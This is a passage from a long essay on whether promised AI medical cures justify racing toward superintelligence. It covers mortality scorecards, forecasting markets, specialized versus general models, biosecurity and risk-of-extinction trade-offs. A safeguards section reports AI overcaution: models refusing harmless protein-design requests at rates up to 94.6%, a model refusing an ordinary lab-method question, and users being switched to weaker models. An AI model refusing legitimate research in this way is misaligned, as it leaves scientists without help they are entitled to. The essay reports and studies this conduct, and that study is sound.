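The American baselines come from *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), which uses death certificates from the whole country. The worldwide baseline comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Death rates are per 100,000 people, adjusted for age.

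| Measure, for 2036 | Baseline | On recent trends | Data source | Supports the promise | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rate | 139.4 | About 116 | CDC | Below 14 | Above 70 |
| US heart disease death rate | 157.6 | About 124 | CDC | Below 16 | Above 79 |
| US Alzheimer's death rate | 27.1 | Unclear | CDC | Below 3 | Above 14 |
| US life expectancy | 79.0 years | About 81 | CDC | Above 85 | Below 82 |
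| Deaths worldwide from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million in 2023 | About 2 million | World Health Organization, UNAIDS | Under 500,000 | Over 1.65 million |

A 90% fall in the three American death rates would support the promise, and a fall of less than half would count against it. Halving the cancer death rate would be a major achievement for medicine, but cancer would not be a relic, because it would still kill hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

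Life expectancy is not very sensitive to cures for single diseases, because people who survive one disease later die of another. Federal researchers once estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years. Mental illness, the fourth item in Amodei's forecast, barely appears in death statistics. The suicide rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024, but most people with depression do not die by suicide, so measuring progress would require a national survey that repeats the same diagnostic questions every few years.

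*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports that final death figures usually appear about 11 months after the year ends. The official result for 2036 would therefore arrive in late 2037, though provisional figures come out several months sooner. Voters could draw a conclusion much earlier. If the cancer death rate stays on its current trend, it will be about 124 in 2032, and it would then have to fall by 42% every year to reach 14 by 2036.

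### How the measures can mislead

The number of AI-discovered drugs can rise without any new drugs, because nobody controls which drugs are called AI-discovered. The Boston study included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases and drugs for which AI had found only the target. The rules are stricter for *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, a question on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money. There, a drug counts only if AI helped to design the molecule.

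A scorekeeper should publish totals under both definitions. By 2031 nearly every drug company will probably use AI somewhere, so a loose definition could cover almost every new drug even if the number of new drugs reaching patients had not risen. The scorecard therefore also counts all approvals.

Even the date of a milestone has to be defined. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) says rentosertib entered phase 3 on July 7, but Insilico did not announce its first patient until September.

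The number of candidates is also a poor measure of how many patients they help. A drug for a rare cancer counts as much as one for lung cancer, which *Cancer statistics, 2026: Charting a course for a national cancer research agenda* lists among the most common cancers in both men and women (Lara and Hershman, 2026). A better measure would multiply the number of patients treated by the benefit seen in the trial. The melanoma vaccine prevented recurrence or death within two years in about 12 of every 100 patients, so giving it to 10,000 similar patients should do the same for about 1,200.

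Better screening can raise cancer survival rates without saving anyone, though these rates are a tempting milestone because they improve sooner than death rates. Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues (2026), in *Recent survival trends in the most fatal cancers in the Nordic countries*, note that in January the American Cancer Society celebrated a five-year survival rate of 70% for all cancers combined. To see how screening can raise such a rate, suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 of them survive for five years. If a new scan then finds harmless tumors in 100 other people, all of whom survive, the survival rate rises from 50% to 75% even though the same 50 people die. AI could cause this problem if some of the extra breast cancers it helped to find in the Swedish trial were harmless.

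Many death rates were falling before AI could have had much effect. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* found that the lung cancer death rate among American men fell by 4.4% a year from 2012 to 2024. If that decline continues, the rate will be more than 40% lower in 2036 than in 2024, even without new AI.

The result also depends on which past trend is used as the baseline. Among men, deaths from ischemic heart disease, which narrows the heart's arteries, fell by 4.4% a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 2% a year afterwards. At the earlier pace, deaths would fall 42% by 2036, compared with 21% at the later pace. An executive who used the slower trend could credit AI with a decline that was no faster than the one before 2011, which happened without AI.

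The US death rate from all causes fell by 4.6% in 2025 to the lowest level on record, but one good year can be misleading. KEYT reported that a sharp drop in drug overdoses probably played a large role, and part of the fall may not be real. Among people aged 85 and over, deaths rose by 1% while the death rate fell by almost 8%, which is possible only if that population grew by about 9% in a year, compared with 4% the year before. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the Census Bureau had changed how it estimates the population, which probably explains some of the jump. Anyone using death rates to test the promise should recalculate the 2024 baselines with the same population method used for later years.

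### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks 339 experts from industry, universities and policy for their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI rarely produce "precise, falsifiable forecasts".

In a survey in June and July 2026, the panel forecast what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly by 2030:

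| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The experts think rapid progress would save more than a million lives a year from these three diseases alone, which is a strong argument for caring about AI in medicine. But even their rapid-progress scenario is far less ambitious than Amodei's forecasts for lifespan and infectious disease. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about the three diseases soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of the deaths.

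Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported another LEAP result, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the world in 2030 most resembles a "rapid progress" scenario. That scenario includes new cancer cures, but also prize-worthy novels and AI that beats any human software engineer. The 23% is therefore a forecast of how panelists will describe the world, not the probability that AI will develop new cures for cancer by 2030.

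Ordinary forecasters have answered more direct questions. In August 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will we get a cure for cancer before 2037?* put the chance at 29%. The market resolves "yes" only if 95% of people diagnosed with cancer in at least four of nine named countries are alive and free of it 18 months later. Those patients must be diagnosed by mid-2035, so if trials and review take 7.5 years, the treatments must enter trials by about the start of 2028, which makes 29% look high. In June 2025, Manifold traders had given the same test an 11% chance of being met before 2030. Accrue listed a different, very small market on a cure before 2030 at 17% in June 2026.

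Manifold's record on a similar question is another reason for doubt. In January 2025, traders on *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 30%, and in December they still put it at 9%. The FDA approved no such drug that year. Also in January, traders saw a 53% chance that the FDA would approve an AI-developed cure for a previously incurable major illness before 2030.

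The drug company Roche has posted narrower questions on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. One asked how many of Insilico's drugs would reach phase 3 by the fall of 2025. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that none would, and none did. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an investigational new drug IND application*, forecasters gave only a 9% chance that the FDA would let a new drug into human trials on computer evidence alone by the end of 2035. If they are right, AI will not soon eliminate cell and animal tests.

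Some people in the industry have made modest forecasts. Diogo Rau, Eli Lilly's chief digital officer, predicted that an AI-discovered drug could reach the market by 2030, according to Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*. If people accept zasocitinib as AI-discovered, it could fulfill his prediction three years early.

Larger markets with real money would attract more careful traders, but they have problems too. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) describes a market on a hantavirus pandemic that started at 19% after alarming news and fell to 5%. It also reports an investigation into a surge of bets placed hours before a Nobel Peace Prize was announced. Employees who saw a drug's trial results early could cheat by betting before the results were public.

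### Who could keep the score

The CDC can score the late tier because it already counts deaths and does not sell AI. Scoring the other two tiers requires deciding which drugs AI discovered. LEAP's organizers could set the definitions and thresholds now and ask a panel of drug researchers to vote on unclear cases. Congress could require the FDA to ask about the use of AI on every new drug application.

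Outside trackers such as AIAIAI.FYI are useful, but they depend on what companies choose to announce. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the data behind the Boston study came from company disclosures instead of independent registries. Federal law requires companies to post the results of many later-phase trials but exempts phase 1 trials.

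To make a fair score possible, companies would have to disclose:

- which steps AI performed, with which system and when, so that readers can separate frontier models from specialized ones
- the date on which the team chose its target
- every candidate, before its first trial begins, and the endpoint that would count as success
- every candidate they drop, and why

The last item would keep failures in the count, such as Verge Genomics' ALS drug, which *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists among the field's setbacks. Companies could reasonably object that drug targets are trade secrets. They could instead give dated records to the scorekeeper, who would publish them once the drug was approved or abandoned.

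### How much one missed milestone should matter

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will help push the US cancer death rate below 14 by 2036. That is double the generous 5% starting estimate for past promises of this kind, to allow for AI being different. In odds, it is 1 to 9. Before the phase 2 results come in, she writes down how likely each outcome would be if the promise were going to come true and if it were not:

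| Successes in the first 30 phase 2 results | If the promise will come true | If it won't |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 50% | 10% |
| 13 to 17 | 30% | 30% |
| 12 or fewer | 20% | 60% |

These numbers are judgments. She gives a poor result a 20% chance even if the promise is true, because the decisive drugs may come from newer models and enter trials too late for the list.

If only 11 drugs succeed, she multiplies her old odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods in the bottom row:

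(1/9) × (20/60) = 1/27

Odds of 1 to 27 are a probability of about 3.6%, so her estimate falls by almost two thirds. If 19 drugs had succeeded, it would have risen to about 36%, and if 15 had succeeded, it would have stayed at 10%.

An optimist who began at 50% and accepted the same table would fall to 25% after the poor result. He and the legislator would still disagree, but both would have lowered their estimates.

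She should be careful with the next milestone, because drugs that fail in phase 2 cannot win approval later. Suppose the FDA has approved only four AI-discovered drugs by the end of 2031. Given the poor phase 2 results, she might have put the probability of so few approvals at 50% if the promise were true and 80% if it were false. Her estimate would then fall from 3.6% to about 2.3%, a much smaller change.

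Amodei might reply that drugs designed around 2022 are not evidence of what today's models can do. He would then enter the same likelihoods in both columns, and a poor result would not change his estimate. That is defensible, but he could not claim a good result as evidence either. He would also need to name another result, due well before 2036, that would make him less confident.

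## Whether the cures depend on a race to more advanced AI

Even if AI passed every milestone on time, that would not show that companies had to race. The argument for racing also holds only if the cures require general models more capable than today's and competition brings those cures sooner than a slower approach would.

### Tools instead of superintelligence

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, disputes the need for such models in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human. He sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. He argues that companies should keep building systems that are strong in one of these, may build systems that are strong in two if they take great care, and should not build systems that are strong in all three. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI". AlphaFold would qualify because it is very capable but narrow, and so would a capable general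 model that answers a biologist's questions but leaves the decisions to her.

Aguirre writes that with tools instead of superintelligence, it "will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", and he considers this a real drawback. He accepts the delay because he thinks people could still build more powerful systems later, once someone can guarantee their safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Roadmap Forward*, a companion to Javorsky's essay, lists what to do in the meantime. It proposes wider use of existing AI tools and of proven measures such as cancer screening. It would also create a national collection of cancer data that links patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes, and require federally funded laboratories to keep electronic notebooks so that the results of failed experiments aren't lost. A nonprofit would take promising but unprofitable drugs through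 trials. Most of these proposals depend more on money or new rules than on better AI, and they would be useful even if superintelligence arrived next year.

But the roadmap contains proposals, not forecasts, so nobody can yet compare its results with those Amodei promises. According to the roadmap, validating a new surrogate endpoint takes at least one full cycle of the disease, so for Alzheimer's this path could also take decades.

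Javorsky notes that the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion was 1.3% of what she says private investors would spend on building superintelligence in 2026. A government could expand cancer research cheaply compared with that spending. Most of those investors would not otherwise have funded cancer research, so the comparison doesn't show that the race is taking money from cancer patients.

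Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly reaches a similar view for commercial reasons. In the March interview that Angelo reported, he said that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps one of a thousand problems in drug discovery, and that the future lies in building more models for such narrow problems. His estimate also suggests a difficulty with this plan, because a thousand narrow models would need a thousand good datasets, and somebody would have to decide which model to use and what to do when two disagree.

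### General models as scientists

Supporters of general models think AI could do that job too. A single model could suggest a target, choose the software to design a molecule, and connect a puzzling result to a paper from another field. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes and rejects a stronger version of this view, in which superintelligence would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and find patterns in forgotten data.

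*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, a laboratory run by OpenAI's GPT-5. Over six rounds of experiments, the model tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost by 40%. People only prepared the chemicals and handled supplies. Cutting this cost is a modest goal compared with curing a disease, but it took a kind of planning that a model like AlphaFold cannot do.

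Customers outside medicine also pay for general models, which helps fund models that medical researchers can use. This helps patients only if those models are good at biology, or if the developer spends some of the income on medical work.

### What head-to-head tests have found

Several tests seem to favor general models. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about proteins first described publicly in 2025, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. The leading commercial models beat the specialized ones by more than 20% in accuracy. But the specialized models were small chatbots trained on text about proteins, and they often failed to give a valid answer. The researchers did not test AlphaFold, which they used to produce some of the protein structures for the test.

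*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between a very large general model and a smaller specialized one trained on the same biological data. On classifying enzymes by the reactions they speed up, the general model scored 72.7 and the specialized one 19.8. The smoother wording of the general model's training data may have helped, but the result suggests that a more capable model can learn more from the same data, which counts against the view that only more data will help.

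General models still can't replace the best scientific tools. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, write that an AI agent cannot accurately predict the structure of an uncharacterized protein without AlphaFold or a related model. They explain that a language model's knowledge is limited to what people have documented, while a protein model learns patterns directly from millions of sequences.

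Combining general AI with specialized tools often works best. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) tested a general model that operated Rosetta, a program that simulates proteins using physics. Together they matched leading specialized models at choosing a sequence for a given protein shape. They also beat human experts at designing with unusual amino acids, for which there is too little data to train a specialized model. So general AI can sometimes make up for missing data, at least where the physics is well understood.

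OpenAI has combined them differently, by adapting GPT-5.5 into a life sciences model called GPT-Rosalind. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, tested both on 750 research tasks written by scientists, and OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives results for three other tests:

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, varied research tasks | 36.1% | 25.7% |
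| MedChemBench, turning molecules into drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench, long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench, help with laboratory work | 63.2% | 55.8% |

OpenAI designed at least three of these tests, sells both models, and has since released stronger general models. Still, the results suggest that specializing a frontier model helps, though often only a little. Liu and colleagues found almost no improvement on tasks that required an exact output, such as a DNA sequence. GPT-Rosalind depends on a frontier model, so it isn't the kind of alternative Ricks has in mind.

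*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) comes closer than any of these comparisons to directly testing whether medicine needs the newest frontier model. Anthropic gave two of its models, Mythos Preview and the less capable Opus 4.8, the same 14 target proteins and 48 hours to design small proteins that would stick to them. Such "binders" can be starting points for drugs. Both models designed the proteins by running specialized open-source software. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. One of them, Adaptyv, says it did not know which model had produced each design.

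Among designs with usable results, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's stuck to their targets (about 104 of 390), compared with 22.6% of Opus 4.8's (about 88 of 390). Chance could easily explain this gap. On one important target, the protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, Opus 4.8 succeeded and the stronger Mythos Preview failed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

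Mythos Preview's success rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, with nearly three times the computing budget per target and a slightly different set of targets. On this task, more computing per target and working on one target at a time may have mattered more than a better model.

The experiment is good evidence that general models can be useful in drug discovery, since Claude produced binders for 14 of 15 proteins. It is also some evidence against the need for a race, because the weaker model did nearly as well with the same free tools. But both models were recent and had 16,000 words of instructions from an expert. A binder design is also much easier to check than a proposed cause of Alzheimer's, and a more capable model might make a bigger difference in finding that cause.

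A better experiment would have several groups of scientists study the same disease with the same data and laboratory budget. Some would have only specialized models, some would add a general model from two years ago, and others would add the newest one. Judges would count how many of each group's targets were validated in human tissue and, eventually, in phase 2 trials. If the groups with the newest model did much better than the rest, medicine would gain from faster progress in frontier AI. If both general models helped about equally, medicine would need general AI but could wait for the next version. If neither helped, Ricks's strategy would look right.

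### Does being ahead bring cures sooner?

If a cure depends on a model that nobody has built yet, and competition brings that model two years earlier, the cure can also arrive two years earlier, even if trials take as long as they do now. Slow trials therefore make delays in AI harmless only if trials are already so crowded with good candidates that a new one would have to wait.

But this is an argument for faster progress, not for any particular company winning. If one company is six months ahead of its closest rival, its lead can bring a cure forward by about six months at most, and only if the company applies the model to medicine right away. Beyond that, the lead mainly affects which company sells the cure.

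The Human Genome Project shows how competition can both speed up research and slow it down. In 1998 Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years. Within months, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. But Celera charged for access to some of its data until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these restrictions, though they lasted two years at most, reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%.

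AI companies and drugmakers have similar reasons for secrecy. *The Roadmap Forward* notes that outsiders can see little of how large drug companies use AI. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) expects gaps in data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models. Secrecy also leads companies to repeat each other's mistakes. If five companies separately test the same wrong target in phase 2 trials, at an average of $59 million each, the last four spend $236 million repeating a failure that the first could have disclosed.

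Some duplication is useful. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as an earlier psoriasis pill but works better. Rivals may also try different approaches to a disease when nobody knows which will work. Publishing the results of failed attempts would keep much of this benefit while reducing waste.

Competition also affects how companies use their computers. A company that fears falling behind has a strong reason to use its next chips for products that sell or for training its next model, even if a cancer project would do more good. A race could produce better models sooner and still leave medical researchers short of computing. Axios expects a "fraught debate" within two or three years over whether using vast amounts of computing for medical research is worth the cost.

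A country's lead has even less effect on when a cure first exists, because medicines cross borders. If the Chinese trial of rentosertib succeeds, Americans could eventually get the drug too, though their regulators may ask for more evidence. A lead does affect who gets a cure first and at what price. Rich countries bought up most of the early Covid vaccines, and the United States has once cut off foreigners' access to a frontier model. A government may reasonably care about national advantage and security of supply, but patients in the losing country might not agree that these made the race worthwhile.

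Aguirre rejects even the national argument. He writes that a race between the United States and China would decide "which nation superintelligence gets first", meaning that the AI would end up in control of the winner. This claim depends on his view of the risks and does not show how quickly either country would cure cancer.

### Does a careful developer have to stay in front?

Anthropic defends its part in the race mainly on safety grounds. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with careful developers at the frontier than with only careless ones. In its view, careful developers there can study the most dangerous models directly, show that safeguards are practical, and have more influence over rules for the whole industry.

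This argument is reasonable if others really would build the same systems at about the same time. But when a careful company releases a better model, it puts pressure on its rivals to catch up, which may speed up the race it worries about. Every company can think of itself as the careful one, and then they all have a reason to hurry. The argument also fails if governments can slow everyone down together. A company that accepts the argument should therefore support binding rules for all frontier developers, as Amodei does when he calls for mandatory testing.

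The argument gives little reason to expect earlier cures. A company a few months behind could still do useful biology, as Opus 4.8's results suggest. It might lose customers, influence and the chance to study the newest risks. Those losses are real, but a company that cites them should defend them as safety or business reasons, without relying on the appeal of a cancer cure.

### Biology that can be misused

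A model that helps scientists understand and change living things can also help someone who wants to cause harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. This does not mean the scientists intended to build weapons. Much of the same knowledge is useful for defense and ordinary medicine, so it is hard for a company to judge a request from its wording alone.

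Choosing specialized models would not avoid the problem. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers usually release such models openly, so anyone can copy and modify them. Removing sensitive data before training can help, but further training may undo the protection. General models add a different risk by reducing the skill needed to use these tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) found that frontier models could already lower the barriers to protein design, although they planned inconsistently. Aguirre accepts that even Tool AI would need strong limits on what developers release publicly.

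Safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein design requests, which ranged from harmless to sensitive. The models' refusal rates varied from 0.1% to 94.6%. In an automated project with many steps, one refusal can stop all the work. Refusing more often did not reliably make a model safer. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing harmless requests from sensitive ones, but it ranked only seventh in how often it refused.

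Anthropic's safeguards have been among the strictest. When Fable 5 detected a risky biology question, it switched the user to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had reduced these switches by about 85%. But according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company still barred work in virology and toxicology. Toxicology is one of the areas where Amodei hopes AI will replace animal tests.

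Researchers can switch to another model when one refuses to help. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a scientist describes asking several models about a method for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download answered, and an expert graded them at 85%. This was a single question, but it illustrates a problem for the claim that careful developers must lead. If their safeguards block too much ordinary science, researchers will move to models that outsiders can modify and nobody can easily monitor.

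Developers can reduce the conflict by vetting users. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organizations it has vetted, so the model can give them more help with sensitive work. Small laboratories and those in poor countries may find it harder to qualify, so the checks need to be quick and affordable.

Companies could also publish how often their models refuse harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) now measures this regularly. In early November, the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, a large improvement for biologists who use it that did not require a race to more advanced AI.

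## Weighing lives lost to delay against the risks of haste

Even if racing brings cures sooner, it could cost more lives than it saves. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, according to the Center for Humane Technology, or about 188,000 a week. A cure that came one week sooner would save some of them. If building advanced AI a year earlier also brought a cure a year earlier, it might save millions.

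Supporters of acceleration call the people who die waiting for a delayed treatment the "invisible graveyard". If an AI system killed 1,000 people, their families would demand an inquiry. If 1,000 patients died because a safety rule delayed a drug, there would be no inquiry, since nobody could identify them. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. This argument assumes only that a death from slow progress is as bad as any other, so people can accept it without accepting Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder.

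Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% over the next three or four years, Fortune (2025) reported. "My father died because of cures that could have happened a few years [earlier]," Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, explaining why it angers him when people call him a doomer who wants to slow AI down. Yet he also wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, so someone can take the deaths caused by delay seriously and still accept some delay.

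### How much added risk cancels the gain

Suppose reaching advanced AI a year sooner saves 10 million lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk means losing 82 million lives on average. The gain disappears if the haste raises the risk of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points (10 million ÷ 8.2 billion), or 1 in 820.

This is the risk that one year of haste adds, not the total risk from AI. An extra year of safety work would justify the delay if it removed at least about an eightieth of a 10% total risk, or about an eighth of a 1% total risk. Nobody can measure how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk, and much of the dispute about racing depends on guesses about that reduction.

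A fuller version of the calculation is:

break-even risk = *p* × (*L* ÷ 8.2 billion) × (*y* ÷ *Y*)

Here *p* is the chance that the promise of cures is true, and *L* is the number of lives a year's acceleration would save if it is. Each saved person gains *y* years, and each person would lose *Y* years in an extinction, about 40 on average.

| Assumptions | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|
| 10 million lives, promise certain, 40 years gained | 0.12% |
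| 1 million lives instead | 0.012% |
| 62 million lives, everyone who dies in a year | 0.76% |
| 50% chance that the promise is true | 0.06% |
| 5% chance | 0.006% |
| 10 years gained instead of 40 | 0.03% |
| 10 million lives, 5% chance, 10 years gained | 0.0015% |

Over these ranges, the acceptable added risk depends most on the number of lives saved, which changes it 62-fold. The chance that the promise is true changes it 20-fold, and the years gained change it fourfold. A gain of ten years is probably more accurate for cancer, which mostly kills older people. If the chance of success is also 5%, the acceptable added risk falls to about 1 in 66,000.

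Haste could also cause harms short of extinction. If it raised the probability of an engineered pandemic that killed 1% of humanity by about 12 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel the gain of 10 million lives. Other harms don't kill anyone, so a count of lives leaves them out. A writer for The Argument who doubts the extinction arguments still thinks AI threatens jobs, schools and "the very core of what it means to be human" more than any earlier technology. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) argues that people mainly fear losing agency and purpose, which a cancer cure would not restore.

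The prospect of much longer lives doesn't justify much more risk if the cures would otherwise arrive a year later. Someone who dies during that year may miss centuries of life, but so does everyone killed in an AI catastrophe, and the two effects cancel. Longer lives justify much more risk only if the alternative is never getting the cures.

### Bostrom's case for moving fairly fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, starts with that alternative. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise kill him. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about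 1,400 years. Building it at once, with a chance *x* that it immediately kills everyone, then beats never building it if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%, a figure that depends almost entirely on ending aging. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it ended only cancer, which federal researchers once estimated would add roughly three years to Americans' lives, the limit would be about 7%.

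But "now or never" is rarely the real choice, as Bostrom recognizes. His next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should launch when

*P* × (*m*₀ + *r*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁

where *P* is the current risk of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which it is falling, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting costs lives through *m*₀ and saves them by lowering *P*. His formula gives these waits:

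| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it improves very quickly. In his models, discounting the future or disliking gambles usually lengthens the waits somewhat, while a better quality of life after launch tends to shorten them.

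These waits are probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would involve less than a third of the deaths his model assumes. If the model instead uses the actual death rate, rising slowly as today's population ages, the wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to about ten years.

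His most detailed model distinguishes the time before anyone can build human-level AI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system exists, because researchers can test it directly, and to slow down after a year or so. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that early burst of safety progress and depends on companies being willing to stop when they are closest to the rewards.

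Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, gave the paper a blunter headline, saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, also reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush, a position he finds "abhorrent". Bostrom himself concludes more mildly that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

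In one of his results, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if some other source of medicine were about to slow aging. In his example, confidence that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years might justify waiting 50 years to launch. Good results from specialized medical AI would therefore weaken the case for racing to superintelligence, because fewer people would die during the wait.

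### Jones on money and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about prosperity. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% gain is worth it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should stop at once.

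As people get richer, they value their lives more and extra money less. How long they should keep using advanced AI despite the extinction risk depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. If it falls slowly, they should accept a total extinction risk of about one in three in return for becoming 55 times richer. If it falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

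His second model treats the danger as a single gamble and adds medicine. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction if successful AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year:

| How quickly extra money loses its appeal | AI only makes people richer | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth would justify little more risk than 10% growth does, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from wealth. Longer life doesn't lose its appeal in the same way. Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of staying alive. This is the best theoretical support for using cures, rather than economic growth, to justify taking risks with AI.

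However, he assumes a very large benefit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in his model, from 100 years to 200. If AI ended only cancer, which causes about 16% of deaths, the 29% in the middle row would fall to about 13%. Even 13% is too high, because many people who survive cancer are old and soon die of something else.

Jones also compares using AI now with never using it, and notes that delay may be better if safety work can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses to the model, and after he corrected an error in his code, pausing came out as the better choice in some cases. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of his scenarios, that justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or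 roughly $300 billion in the United States, on reducing the danger. A model that justifies large risks for the sake of longer life can therefore also justify spending heavily to reduce them.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people alive today and prevent future generations from being born. If 130 million people would otherwise be born each year for the next 1,000 years, extinction would cost about 138 billion lives. Counting these future lives would lower the break-even risk for saving 10 million people from 0.12% to 0.007%.

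Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second's delay in settling the stars in our part of the universe loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of all potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, speeding up by a year justifies an added risk of less than one in a billion, a limit over a million times stricter than 0.12%.

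One can reject this argument by denying that people who never exist have lost anything. The 2003 paper said that anyone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people need the technology to arrive before they die. The 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops that side of the argument, so it isn't a reversal. When Bostrom posted it on a web forum, he warned that he had left out the analysis of future generations, which would matter to any overall judgment.

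Jones finds that giving the future more weight can also favor taking more risk. If AI increases wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, this extra weight lowers the acceptable risk toward zero. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because countless future people would live longer too. That result again depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a careful society would get the same cures a few years later, nearly all of those future people would benefit anyway, which restores the case for caution.

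### A patient who would wait

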